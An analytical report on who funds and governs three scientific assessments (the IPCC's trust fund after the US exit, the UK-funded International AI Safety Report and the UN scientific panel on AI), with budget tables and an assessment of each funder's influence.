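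The halt also affected the technical support unit for Working Group III, which assesses ways to cut emissions. The unit had an American part and a Malaysian part. In February 2025 NASA, the US space agency, ended the contract for the American staff. The United States had also helped pay for the Malaysian part, with earmarked contributions in 2023 and 2024. For 2025 the earmarked contributions came from Australia, New Zealand, Norway and Sweden.

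That helped to keep the Malaysian staff at work but left less money for the general budget. Australia's only payment in the first half of 2025, CHF 96,219, went entirely to the Malaysian team. Working Group III depended on one government far more than the fund as a whole did. The American exit removed about a quarter of the IPCC's annual income and one of the two teams in the Working Group III unit.

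In January 2026 Trump announced that the United States would withdraw from the IPCC. US payments had already stopped, so this did not further reduce the fund's income. It did make the payments less likely to resume, because a later government will probably have to reverse the withdrawal before paying again.

Individual Americans remained involved in the IPCC. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that Kate Calvin, the American co-chair of Working Group III, was still answering governments' questions about the group's progress in March 2026. By the autumn, Ko Barrett, an American who was WMO's deputy secretary-general, was running the IPCC secretariat on an interim basis.

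### What fell by 30 per cent?

Press reports often cite a figure of "roughly 30 per cent", but they disagree about what it measures. Inside Climate News reported that the value of the trust fund had dropped by that much in recent years, partly because of the loss of American money. The Lowy Institute put the American shortfall alone at roughly 30 per cent of the fund's value.

In March 2026 the IPCC published a fundraising paper with preliminary accounts for 2025. The fund spent CHF 6.9 million that year and received CHF 3.8 million, so its cash balance fell 17 per cent, from CHF 17.8 million to CHF 14.7 million. Annual income fell 28 per cent from 2024, when the United States had provided 27 per cent of it. The Lowy Institute's figure is therefore about right for a year's income but wrong for the fund's value, since one American payment was worth only 8 per cent of the balance at the start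 of 2025.

The Inside Climate News figure could still be right if it covers a longer period. A fall of 30 per cent to CHF 14.7 million implies an earlier balance of about CHF 21 million, which is possible because the fund also ran a deficit in 2024. But the United States cannot have caused that deficit, because its 2024 contribution was its largest since 2016.

Most of the fall in the IPCC's income came before the United States stopped contributing. Contributions dropped from CHF 8.8 million in 2023 to CHF 5.3 million in 2024, mostly because the European Union's contribution nearly disappeared. The United States accounts for roughly a quarter of the total decline of about CHF 5 million between 2023 and 2025. Some of the rest may reflect how European grants were recorded, but the accounts still show that the IPCC was in financial trouble before Trump returned to office.

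### How long will the money last?

The secretariat was already cutting back. It reduced staff travel, scheduled meetings back to back, found outside money for its pavilions at climate summits and left a junior post vacant. In July 2025 it wrote to governments asking for more money.

In the fundraising paper, the secretariat combined three levels of contributions with its three versions of the work for 2026 to 2029, which ranged from fully in person to fully online. In the middle version, governments would still meet in person, as would authors at their final drafting meeting. The secretariat also set aside CHF 5 million as the likely cost of closing the organisation in an orderly way.

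| Contributions, 2026–2029 | Work as planned | Mostly online, less translation | Fully online, no translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to spending | CHF 32.9m needed in total; balance stays at 14.7m | CHF 26.2m needed; balance stays at 14.7m | CHF 17.4m needed; balance stays at 14.7m |
| Just enough to leave CHF 5m at the end of 2029 | CHF 5.8m a year | CHF 4.1m a year | CHF 1.9m a year |
| Same as 2025 (CHF 3.8m a year) | Fund empty by the end of 2028 | CHF 3.7m left at the end of 2029 | CHF 12.5m left at the end of 2029 |

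The fund would run out under only one of the nine combinations, in which contributions stay unchanged and the work goes ahead as planned. The balance would fall below the CHF 5 million reserve in the second half of 2027 and reach zero around the end of 2028. According to the paper's rounded figures, the fund would be about CHF 100,000 short at that point, so one modest extra payment would keep it going into 2029. By the end of 2029, the shortfall would be CHF 3 million.

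If the United States had kept paying its 2024 amount through 2029, it would have closed most of that gap, and the fund would have ended the period with about CHF 2.8 million instead of a deficit. The IPCC could have finished its current round of reports, the seventh assessment, but only by drawing on the closing-down reserve.

Around the time of the March meeting, Skea told Inside Climate News that the IPCC should have enough money to finish the reports planned through 2029, with risks in some "worst-case" scenarios. "I don't have existential angst about it at the moment," he said. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that the secretariat warned at the meeting that the fund would be empty by the end of 2028 on its current trajectory, and that Japan's delegate called the situation alarming.

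Skea's optimism is defensible. Contributions of about CHF 4.6 million a year, a fifth more than in 2025, would pay for all the planned work through 2029, with nothing left over. The South Korean and Swedish increases would cover about a third of that rise. If donors gave no more, the IPCC could still finish its work by moving most meetings online.

The "worst-case" scenario, in which the fund runs out, is misnamed. It assumes that donors give what they gave last year and the IPCC does what it has planned, so it is closer to a forecast of what happens if nobody acts. All nine combinations that keep the planned spending have contributions at or above the 2025 level. If France also stopped contributing, the fund would run out well before the end of 2028. The European Union's delegate warned the meeting against assuming that past contributors would keep giving the same amounts. The secretariat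 should take that warning seriously, given how much the European Union's own contributions have varied.

PINA reported a warning in June 2026 that only 19 per cent of that year's approved budget had arrived. The IPCC was short of money, but less severely than this figure suggests, because donors tend to pay late in the year. By the end of June 2025 the fund had received CHF 1.17 million, or 11 per cent of that year's revised budget, and more than two thirds of the year's money came in the second half. If governments approved the CHF 12.06 million budget that the secretariat proposed for 2026, 19 per cent was about CHF 2.3 million, roughly double the amount received a year earlier. The IPCC also expected to spend only CHF 8.8 million of its 2026 budget.

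### A fund the IPCC could not spend

The more immediate danger in 2026 was the members' failure to approve a budget. Governments had been arguing for more than two years about when the three main reports should appear, especially whether all three should be ready for a UN review of climate action in 2028. This dispute held up the budget because a budget has to list the meetings planned for each year.

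Saudi Arabia's delegate had already warned in March that putting off the timetable risked governments not approving the budget, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, and suggested considering the timetable and budget together. India's delegate questioned the number of meetings the secretariat had assumed in its projections.

The timetable also affects whether the money lasts. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026), a report for the campaigning organisation Third World Network, sets out the four timetables that governments were considering in October. In the two fastest, all three reports would be finished by September or October 2028. In the slowest, the report on impacts would follow in April 2029 and the one on cutting emissions in July 2029. If contributions and the planned work stayed the same, the fund would run out before either of these two reports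 was finished. This comparison is inexact because a slower timetable would also push some spending into later years, but the risk of a shortfall gives governments that want a later date a reason to help pay for it.

The failed October session in Addis Ababa left the IPCC with what Carbon Brief called a "serious funding crisis". *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit* (Berwyn, 2026) reported that scientists working on the reports published an open letter in early November about the shortage of money and the missing timetable. By December, Skea was using the word "existential" himself. The new threat was that the secretariat would lose permission to spend the money it had, so he had not necessarily changed his mind about the donors.

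Early on 4 December, governments agreed on the partial budget for 2027 but put off the timetable again, until a session in Singapore in March. The IPCC announced that it could continue work on all its planned reports. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) quoted Robert Vautard, a co-chair of the working group on climate science, who called the announcement "optimistic" and even "misleading". He said work could go on, "but under very difficult conditions".

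Early accounts that reached Carbon Brief suggest that the decision allows work to continue until the Singapore session but leaves other important steps in the assessment undecided. If so, the secretariat has gained about three months, and authors still can't be sure which of their later meetings will take place.

### What the American exit changed

When the United States stopped contributing, the fund lost about CHF 1.4 million a year. That would pay for about 360 journeys at the secretariat's planning rate, or about a quarter of the travel in the 2026 budget.

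The IPCC is still paying for those journeys, but from its savings. In February 2026 the fund covered travel for 18 of the 62 people at a meeting of the IPCC's elected leadership, according to the IPCC's *Report by the Secretariat* (2026). At the March session, 106 of 195 countries were present, fewer than some members wanted. But Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that some members with limited resources stayed at home because the timetable was not on the agenda at first.

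The most visible loss of participation came at the online session in December, when many African delegations could not take part. The American exit may have contributed, since meeting in person for three days would have cost about CHF 690,000 at standard rates, nearly half of the annual American contribution. But the session was held only because the one in October had collapsed, and the short notice would have made an in-person meeting difficult even with plenty of money.

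If contributions stay low, participation will be affected mainly from 2027 onwards, and governments already disagree about who should bear the effect. In March, France wanted the IPCC to look at virtual meetings to save money, and Belgium suggested holding only one procedural session a year. Bahrain and Algeria insisted on meeting in person, and Kenya's delegate said broad participation by developing countries was essential to the IPCC's legitimacy.

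After hearing that the fund was running out, governments at the same meeting discussed the briefings that help delegates prepare for a session. Holding them in person cost about CHF 530,000 each time, more than a third of the American contribution. France proposed holding them remotely for almost nothing, while Saudi Arabia wanted them in person for reasons of equity. Governments agreed to keep the briefings but could not agree on the format, which they left to the secretariat.

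Governments first failed to agree on a timetable in January 2024, when Biden was president and the United States was still paying, so the US exit did not cause the delay. The shortage of money has since made the dispute a bigger problem, because the IPCC cannot afford many more sessions that end without a decision.

No one can tell yet whether the findings will change, because none of the main reports of the seventh assessment has come out. A special report on cities, which governments are due to consider in Singapore in March 2027, should provide the first evidence. Working Group III deserves the closest attention because it lost its American support staff. With fewer staff, it could handle review comments more slowly or give authors less help, which might weaken its report even if no one in Washington asked for a different conclusion.

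There is also little sign that the United States gained influence by leaving. The IPCC's members decide by consensus, so the governments with the most visible power over it in 2026 were those that could withhold their agreement. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia have been among the loudest supporters of a later timetable, according to Carbon Brief. Together they have provided about 0.2 per cent of the fund's recorded contributions since 1989. Many of the governments that wanted the reports sooner were large donors, but they could not use their funding to override those objections.

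## Who pays for the International AI Safety Report, and does it matter that one government does?

The UK government signs the contracts for the International AI Safety Report and employs most of its secretariat. No other government has to approve the spending, so the report cannot get stuck over a budget as the IPCC did in October 2026.

The UK has published contracts worth just under £1 million, but not the full cost. The Report's rules protect its wording fairly well but do less to protect its scope, and they don't guarantee another edition.

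### What the UK pays for

The Report dates from the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. As host, the UK asked Yoshua Bengio to chair a review of the capabilities and risks of frontier AI (the most advanced systems), according to *Yoshua Bengio commissioned by the UK*, published by Mila, the Montreal research institute he founded. Kyle (2025), then the minister responsible for technology, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the UK had also supported the work through a secretariat. The secretariat sits in what is now the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models.

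The best evidence on cost is three contracts from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which housed the Institute until 2026.

| Contract | Supplier | Value | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report, including an interim version | Mila | £200,000 | Concluded August 2024 |
| Second report: hiring and paying writers and production staff | Mila | £720,000 | June 2025 to March 2026 |
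| Translation of the second report | Acolad | up to £62,820 | September 2025 to February 2026 |
| Total | | £982,820 | |

The first contract went to Mila without competition, on the ground that nobody else could supply the services, according to DSIT's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). It covered the interim version, which had come out three months before the contract was concluded. Either Mila had started work before it had a contract, or the early work had another source of money.

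DSIT explained the second contract more fully. In *International Resource* (2025), it said it needed an outside organisation to find, hire and pay the people who would produce the next edition, including "technical specialists to write content", designers, proofreaders and a copy-editor. DSIT awarded the contract in May 2025, again without competition. A commercial company got the translation work, under a contract that DSIT (2025) published that October.

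The UK pays for the writing of the Report, whereas the IPCC's largest expense is flying unpaid authors to meetings. The writers' fees are probably modest. If Mila had divided the whole £720,000 equally among the 33 people on the 2026 edition's writing team, each would have received about £22,000, and the money also had to cover the production staff. DSIT's notices do not show which writers took a fee, or whether Bengio did.

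Secretariat salaries are the main missing cost. The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists nine secretariat staff from the AI Security Institute and five from Mila, but not their hours. If the nine worked on nothing else for a year and each cost the government £70,000 (both assumptions are guesses), they would add £630,000, bringing the edition's total to about £1.4 million. That is still far less than the IPCC spends in a year.

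The government does not seem to have published a separate budget for the Report. When a member of the House of Lords asked in March 2026 about strengthening the Institute's resources and partnerships, the minister gave no figures and did not mention the Report (Lloyd, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). The Institute's total budget would be a poor guide to the Report's cost, because the Institute also tests AI models and funds research.

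### Has any other government paid?

DSIT's notices list no partner that shared the cost, and the notice for the first contract rules out European Union funds. The published figures therefore give an effective number of cash donors of 1.0.

If a second government helps pay for the Report, it is most likely Canada's, because Mila is based there. The federal government funds Mila under its national AI strategy through an agreement that runs to 2026–27, according to the Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions*. Mila has also announced a $36 million grant from Quebec. Some of this money may pay for offices or salaries that the Report also uses, which would make Canada an indirect contributor. But both grants are for Mila's general research and training, and neither is tied to the Report.

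Canada committed $1 million to the Alignment Project, a programme at the UK's AI Security Institute that gives grants to researchers who work on making AI safe, according to BetaKit's *Canada's AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*. This money was not for the International AI Safety Report. The two governments renewed their partnership on AI security in October 2026. The plans in the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) include shared standards and possible staff exchanges, but nothing on the Report.

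Other governments contribute people's time. About 30 countries each nominate a member of the Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* lists many nominees who are officials, such as Canada's chief science adviser, so their own governments pay for the time they spend reading. The phrase "governments that have supported its development" in the 2026 edition's disclaimer may refer to this contribution.

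### How far the rules limit the funder

The Report has had written rules, agreed by the chair and the advisory panel, since February 2024. Under the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair has the final say over the scope, the choice of writers and the wording, and the panel only advises. If panel members cannot agree on a passage, the chair decides, and those who still object can have their view recorded in a footnote or an appendix.

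The panel's rules limit what the UK can do to the text. Its nominee in July 2025 was Chris Johnson, the chief scientific adviser at DSIT, the department that signed the contracts. His comments had no more force than those of the nominee from Kenya or China, and Bengio, the chair, was free to reject them. The panel also makes quiet pressure riskier, because more than 30 nominees see a near-final draft and any of them can object on the record if a passage reads like British policy. But they may never hear of a topic that somebody talked the chair out of a year earlier, so they can't object to its omission.

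The rules have no clause on funding, so they do not require the UK to publish a budget or give notice before it stops paying. They also do not specify who appoints the chair, which may be the most important gap. According to DSIT's notice of April 2025, Bengio was "a direct Ministerial Appointment", and the Secretary of State had agreed to extend it by 12 months. The main protection against the funder's influence is that the chair alone makes the decisions, but the funder chooses the chair, for one edition at a time.

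While Bengio holds the post, this is less alarming than it sounds, because the government also depends on him. DSIT justified giving Mila the contract by arguing that the writers had to be accountable to Bengio and that no other organisation could achieve this. A minister who pressed for changes to the text would risk a public resignation by one of the world's best-known AI researchers, and the Report would then lose much of its authority. Bengio also has other platforms, including the UN Panel, which he co-chairs, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). A less famous successor would have the same formal powers but much less leverage over the government.

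It is also unclear which rules applied to the second edition. The detailed rules, which gave the chair the final say, covered only the two versions of the first report and called for a review before any more were published. In July 2025, with the second edition well under way, the UK government's page for the rules, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), showed only one change since 2024, to the list of panel members. A revised version may exist elsewhere, since the Report now has its own website. Bengio and colleagues state that the writing team, under the chair's leadership, "jointly had full discretion" over the content. This suggests the practice continued, but a panel member who objected would have less to appeal to in a sentence in the finished report than in a written procedure.

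### Who works for whom

Funders can influence an assessment through the staff they employ, even without giving them instructions. The secretariat's duties under the 2024 rules make this possible. Its staff advise the chair on who should write the report, collect the panel's comments and coordinate the edits that follow. They also advise on making the text suitable for a policy audience, which partly involves choosing its tone and emphasis.

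Most of the people who do this work have careers in a British government institute. If they know that ministers dislike a topic, they could give it a little less space in a briefing note, perhaps without noticing. They also have a second conflict of interest. The Institute researches the risks of advanced AI and how to test for them, so its staff are helping to organise a review of a field in which their employer has a major role.

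Hiring the writers through Mila makes them somewhat more independent of the government, because they answer to Bengio rather than to a British official. Most of them also do not need the money. In the 2026 edition, 31 of the 33 writers gave an affiliation with a university, research institute or other organisation, and two were independent. A researcher with a post at Stanford or Princeton has little to lose by annoying the British government. But Mila's contract came from DSIT and lasted only ten months, so anyone at Mila whose job depended on it had reason to want it renewed.

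The British state owns the 2026 edition under Crown copyright, but this is less worrying than it looks because an open licence lets anyone copy and adapt the text if they credit the source. If the UK lost interest, another host could build on that edition without asking permission. Ownership would matter more before publication, since the rules include no procedure for dealing with a funder that refuses to release a finished draft. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also has a number in DSIT's research series, like an ordinary departmental study. Neither this nor Crown copyright helps the Report with governments that already suspect it of being a British product.

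### Did British priorities change the Report?

The UK influenced the Report most clearly at the start, when it openly commissioned a review of frontier AI and its risks. The Report is therefore about risk. A government more interested in AI for farming or schools would have commissioned a different review. The other countries at Bletchley Park supported the idea, but the UK chose the chair and paid for the work.

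The renaming of the AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute in February 2025 is a second possible case, but it is harder to judge. DSIT said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. The change followed some controversy over whether the government was losing interest in safety.

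Planning for the second edition began that same month and ran until July. The edition came out a year later and covered less than the first, because Bengio and colleagues had restricted it to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and dropped bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. The secretariat's host had just turned towards security when planning began, and the report then dropped several topics that had little to do with security.

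But Bengio gives other reasons in his foreword. He writes that the change followed extensive consultation, that rigorous analysis is especially useful where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report would complement the UN Panel's. The last reason is plausible because diplomats were already negotiating over the UN Panel before it was formally created in August 2025. The report's contents also do not fit the Institute's new emphasis very well. The second edition kept a chapter on jobs and added one on human autonomy, which an editor who wanted a security report would have been unlikely to do. It also kept loss of control, the possibility that AI systems start to operate outside anyone's control, which belongs to the older safety agenda.

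The timing is suggestive, but the contents point more towards Bengio's explanation. The contracts, the rules and the Report contain no sign that the UK asked for a change to the text, though such a request probably wouldn't appear in them. Better evidence may exist, because the secretariat has to collate the panel's comments and so presumably has a file showing what the British nominee asked for and what the writers did about it. Publishing that file would cost almost nothing and would do more for the Report's credibility than another assurance of independence.

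### The case for a single funder

The UK's arrangement is fast. The interim report came out in May 2024, six months after Bengio received the commission. The first full report followed in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with shorter updates in between. By contrast, the IPCC's members first failed to agree on a timetable in January 2024 and had still not agreed on one in December 2026.

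Some of that speed is unrelated to funding, because the Report is narrower than an IPCC assessment and governments do not approve it line by line. Ten funders could have kept the same rules, but each would probably have wanted a say in the chair, the scope and the budget before paying. That might have delayed the Report past the summits it was written for.

A single funder also saves the staff from seeking donors, writing progress reports in each donor's format, or delaying hiring until a pledge arrives. This arrangement means the Report doesn't lose money when another government withdraws. The United States had a nominee on the advisory panel in July 2025 but was not listed among the participating countries in the 2026 edition. The Report lost an adviser but, unlike the IPCC, no known income.

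Finding another host is difficult too. Carnegie Endowment (2024) considered three possible permanent homes for a report on the risks of advanced AI and found a problem with each. The international network of AI safety institutes was the obvious choice, but its future was uncertain. The OECD had done similar work well but was somewhat exclusive, since its members are mostly rich countries. The International Science Council was less politically contentious but had weaker funding. Giving the job to the UN, alongside a broader UN report on AI, risked making the Report slower, less focused and less independent. According to Lloyd's answer, the UK's own Institute coordinates the network of institutes, so the network now looks less like an alternative than it did.

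### The case against

Relying on one funder means that one decision can end the project. The Report has no known savings like those that have kept the IPCC going. Even without any hostility to the Report, a minister could let the contract lapse during a spending review, or a new government could lose track of a small item while reorganising departments.

The second of these became a real possibility in July 2026, when the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT. The AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office, along with responsibility for AI strategy and for getting the public sector to use AI, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The secretariat presumably moved with it. The staff are formally no less independent than before, since DSIT had also combined these roles, but the department that signed all three contracts no longer exists. The Institute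 for Government, a think tank, warned that moving responsibilities around would create more uncertainty and a loss of focus.

Reliance on the UK also affects how other countries see the Report. A government that dislikes a finding can dismiss the whole Report as British, and can point to the copyright line, the ministerial appointment and the staff list as evidence. The Carnegie Endowment wanted a more globally inclusive successor with a permanent institutional home. Governments that had paid a share would find it harder to dismiss the result, and would have more reason to defend it if the UK cut its funding.

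Several governments could afford to share the cost of the report. The two published contracts for the second edition came to £782,820, which eight governments could have covered for less than £100,000 each. It would be harder for them to agree on who appoints the chair.

On balance, relying on a single funder made sense when the Report began but is a poor way to sustain it. In 2023 no comparable international review existed, and waiting for a coalition of donors would have delayed the first one. By 2026 the Report had a reputation and a working method, so the UK could have brought in other funders without starting over. The rules do nothing to address the danger that the UK will stop paying. That is a larger danger than the UK rewriting the findings, which seems a small risk while Bengio is chair.

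### Who will pay for the next edition?

By early December 2026, no contract or funding announcement for a third edition had become public. Mila's contract for the second edition ended on 31 March, and DSIT described an extension of Bengio's appointment that covered only that edition.

The lack of a contract notice for a third edition is a slightly bad sign. In April 2025, DSIT announced its plan to hire Mila for the second edition, which came out about ten months later. On the same schedule, a third edition in February 2027 would have needed a contract by spring 2026. But the contract for the first report came after the interim version was out, so a missing notice does not prove that nobody is working on the next one. That edition could also come out later in 2027.

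British politics gives reasons both to doubt and to expect that the UK will keep funding the report. On the day the government announced the break-up of DSIT, members of the House of Lords pressed ministers to clarify the funding and strategy for AI and science (Saran, 2026, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*). Burnham has since promised to put AI at the heart of the UK's G20 presidency in 2027. That ambition gives the government an obvious reason to keep paying for a cheap and well-known report that already carries its name.

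The report also has no permanent host. In January 2025 DSIT expected talks at the UN and among the AI safety institutes to inform the choice, but the secretariat was still in London when the second edition came out. The UK government has promised to provide the secretariat in the meantime. That promise does not mention the writers, whom the UK has paid through separate contracts with Mila, so the UK could keep it and still not fund anyone to write a third edition.

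## Who pays for the UN's scientific panel on AI?

The UN Panel produced its first report with staff on loan from UN bodies and with donations from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a foundation set up by eBay's founder. The UN has named these donors but does not seem to have published how much each gave.

The only public figures on the Panel's funding are for a broader trust fund and a single gift from Spain. Based on these figures, Spain appears to be the donor whose withdrawal would hurt the Panel most. The UN office that handles the money appears to have more day-to-day power over the Panel than any donor.

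### A mandate without a budget

The General Assembly provided no new money when it created the Panel in August 2025. In paragraph 10 of resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), it asked the Secretary-General to arrange secretariat support "within existing resources and mandates". In UN budget language, this means that states will not pay more for the new task, so the Secretary-General has to take staff and money from other work. The Assembly suggested drawing on the whole UN system, including the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, where UN bodies coordinate their work on AI.

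In paragraph 11, the Assembly encouraged states, companies, financial institutions, foundations and other donors to support the Panel with voluntary contributions, for example by paying for people from developing countries to travel. The appeal also covers the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the annual meeting at which the Panel presents its report, so the two have to share whatever donors give. The Assembly wanted these contributions "made public in the interest of full transparency", but it did not specify who should publish them, when, or whether naming the donor is enough.

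The IPCC's members have to agree on a budget, which commits them to a spending plan but does not oblige them to pay for it. The resolution does not require this for the Panel. Governments therefore cannot freeze the Panel's spending as they froze the IPCC's in October 2026, but they have also never agreed on how much money it needs.

In February 2026, before the Panel had any members, Sherwin Bryce-Pease of South African Broadcasting raised the problem of its funding. When Guterres presented his 40 nominees in *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, Bryce-Pease read paragraph 10 back to him. He pointed out that the UN expected to run out of cash in July, the month of the first Global Dialogue, and asked how a system with no money would support the Panel.

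Guterres replied that there would be "a lot of possibilities of finding funding" for a purpose of global interest. He also expected member states to pay their dues. When another questioner asked why he was confident that the United States would pay, he said it was a matter of obligation, not confidence. Donors did fund the first report.

### Four donors and no amounts

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) named its donors on the last page of its *Preliminary Report*, which the UN published on 1 July 2026. The secretariat thanked the three governments and the Omidyar Network Fund for "financial and in-kind contributions" and wrote that the Panel "would not have been able to carry out its responsibilities" without them.

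Taken literally, this means that the existing resources in paragraph 10 were not enough. That is plausible. The members held more than 60 meetings online and one three-day meeting in person, and the UN is unlikely to have had spare money for travel in a year when it was struggling to pay its bills. The wording may also be partly courtesy, since a secretariat that needs more donations has good reason to emphasize how much its donors matter.

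The sums were probably small. At the IPCC's planning rate of CHF 4,000 per journey, bringing all 40 Panel members to a meeting would cost CHF 160,000. A full edition of the International AI Safety Report may cost around £1.4 million. If the Panel's first report cost about as much, which is only a guess, any one of its three donor governments could easily have paid for it alone.

The Assembly asked for contributions to be public, and a list of donors' names barely meets that request. As Tucker and colleagues pointed out, the list does not separate cash from in-kind support, so Japan may have given a large grant or lent a member of staff for a few weeks. No public source appears to give the amounts that the four donors contributed to the Panel in 2026.

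The Panel has four named donors, so its effective number of donors is at most 4.0, which it would reach only if all four gave the same amount. Its support is therefore more concentrated than that of the IPCC's trust fund, which had an effective number of 8.7 in 2024. It is probably less concentrated than that of the International AI Safety Report, which has one known cash donor.

### What Spain gave

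In May 2025, before the Panel existed, Spain's government signed an agreement to give €3 million to ODET, the UN office that now coordinates the Panel's secretariat. According to *Spain signs agreement with the UN to establish a division* (2025), published by the Spanish prime minister's office (La Moncloa), no country had made a more ambitious voluntary contribution to the UN's work on AI governance.

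The gift was tied to Valencia, which was recovering from severe floods, and ODET agreed to open a division there. The division's staff would research AI standards, develop policy and rate risks. They would also spend two years supporting the secretariats of initiatives linked to the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which states promised to create a scientific panel on AI.

The Panel may therefore have received some of the €3 million. However, Spain has not published a breakdown, and research on standards is not the Panel's job. By April 2026 the UN had an AI governance laboratory in Valencia, probably the division that Spain had paid for. In *Coordination meeting with the head of the UN’s AI Governance Laboratory* (2026), published by Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation, a Spanish official called the laboratory a future "knowledge producer" and said that Spain had been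 key to creating the Panel.

Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations on resolution 79/325. When the General Assembly appointed the Panel's members, Spain offered to host their first in-person meeting, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The Panel met in Madrid in April 2026, and the meeting opened in the lower house of parliament. The prime minister and two other ministers attended, according to La Moncloa's *UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026).

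Parliament provided the room for the meeting, and IE University hosted a working dinner for the members, but neither the Spanish government nor the Panel seems to have said who paid for the plane tickets and hotels. Spain is the most likely payer, since it hosted the meeting and the Panel lists it as a donor, but the money could also have come from ODET or another donor.

Bengio, one of the Panel's co-chairs, told the General Assembly in June that the discussions at the Madrid meeting had been crucial for the report's structure and scope, according to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), an automatic transcript. The members also formed a small group there that later handled urgent editorial decisions.

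Spain, a donor, hosted the discussions in which the Panel worked out what to cover, and its leader spoke at the opening. Sánchez (2026), in *Speech by the President of the Government of Spain*, told the members that a handful of companies were deciding the future of AI. He called this "silent colonialism" and said that 74 per cent of the world's computing capacity for AI was in one country. Ten weeks later the Panel published a report with a section on how few companies and countries can train the most advanced models. According to the report, the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers.

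This overlap is poor evidence of influence. Similar estimates were already circulating, and a panel on AI's impacts could hardly have left out the industry's concentration. Russia and Morocco, which are not among the Panel's donors, raised the same concern at the June briefing. But Spain, unlike most governments, had the chance to address the authors in person while they were still settling the report's scope.

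Bengio asked governments for more money at the June briefing. He told them that further meetings in person would be vital and that it was "necessary to continue funding such initiatives, please". None of the delegations that spoke afterwards offered any money. Germany, Japan and Spain did not speak in their own names. The delegate from France, which is not among the Panel's named donors, urged the Panel to stay free of "any considerations of power and money".

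By a rough calculation, Spain may provide 59 per cent of the Panel's money, which would make the effective number of donors about 2.4. This assumes that all of Spain's €3 million, about $3.3 million at the time, went to the Panel and that the other three donors gave $750,000 each. Both assumptions are guesses, and the first almost certainly overstates Spain's contribution. But Spain also supplied the venue and, probably, a team in Valencia, neither of which the calculation includes.

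### The Digital Cooperation Fund

The UN's Digital Cooperation Fund, a shared account started in 2023 to pay for UN projects on digital technology, from AI governance to open-source software, can also receive donations for the Panel. The fund's secretariat appealed for money for the Panel in its annual report for 2025, *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026). It set a target of $4 million for a project on digital public infrastructure, such as identity and payment systems, but gave no target for the Panel.

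According to the Digital Cooperation Fund's *Terms of Reference* (2025), three UN bodies have votes on the fund's steering committee: ODET (the chair), the UN University and the UN Development Programme (UNDP). The UNDP office that keeps the accounts attends without a vote. If the committee cannot reach consensus, the chair decides. Donors have no seat, but the committee may invite them to join advisory groups for particular projects. These groups cannot make decisions.

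The fund also asks donors not to earmark their money. A donor that insists may restrict its contribution to one of the fund's broad themes, such as AI governance, but not to a particular UN organisation or a single project. Germany, for example, could give money for AI governance in general but could not require the fund to spend that money on the Panel, let alone on a chapter about a topic of interest to the German government.

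The steering committee's control over spending is good protection against donors who want to pay for work on a particular topic. It also gives donors a reason to avoid the fund, because a foreign ministry that wants to support the Panel cannot be sure that the committee won't spend its money on the Global Dialogue instead. The UNDP office keeps 1 per cent of each contribution for overheads, and the UN bodies that carry out the projects normally take another 7 per cent.

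*Financial Reporting on Sources and Uses of Funds*, the fund's certified accounts from the UNDP Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office, lists every contribution up to the end of 2025 in US dollars.

| Donor | Up to the end of 2024 | 2025 | Total | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates Foundation | 1,250,000 | 750,000 | 2,000,000 | 23.3% |
| Global Impact | 1,175,200 | 0 | 1,175,200 | 13.7% |
| Netherlands | 1,081,081 | 0 | 1,081,081 | 12.6% |
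| Switzerland | 509,480 | 270,417 | 779,897 | 9.1% |
| Germany | 753,086 | 0 | 753,086 | 8.8% |
| Omidyar Network Fund | 350,000 | 400,000 | 750,000 | 8.7% |
| Saudi Arabia | 648,000 | 0 | 648,000 | 7.6% |
| Finland | 545,291 | 0 | 545,291 | 6.4% |
| United Arab Emirates | 500,000 | 0 | 500,000 | 5.8% |
| Italy | 217,700 | 0 | 217,700 | 2.5% |
| Singapore | 110,000 | 0 | 110,000 | 1.3% |
| Czech Republic | 19,880 | 0 | 19,880 | 0.2% |
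| Total | 7,159,718 | 1,420,417 | 8,580,135 | 100% |

Over the whole period, the effective number of donors was 7.9, so the fund's income was spread almost as widely as the IPCC's in 2024. In 2025 only three donors paid, and the effective number fell to 2.5. The Gates Foundation gave 53 per cent of that year's money, and together with the Omidyar Network Fund it gave 81 per cent. Switzerland, the only government to contribute, gave the rest. Some of the other donors may have paid once for several years of work, but the fund's income still fell. The fund raised $1.42 million in 2025 and passed $2.88 million on to UN bodies, so its balance fell from $4.39 million to $3.09 million, enough for about one more year at that rate of spending.

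These accounts cover all of the fund's projects rather than the Panel specifically, and they end before the Assembly appointed the Panel's members. By then, Japan and Spain had never paid into the fund, and Germany had paid only once, in December 2023, twenty months before the Assembly created the Panel. Of the four donors that the Panel thanked, only the Omidyar Network Fund contributed in 2025.

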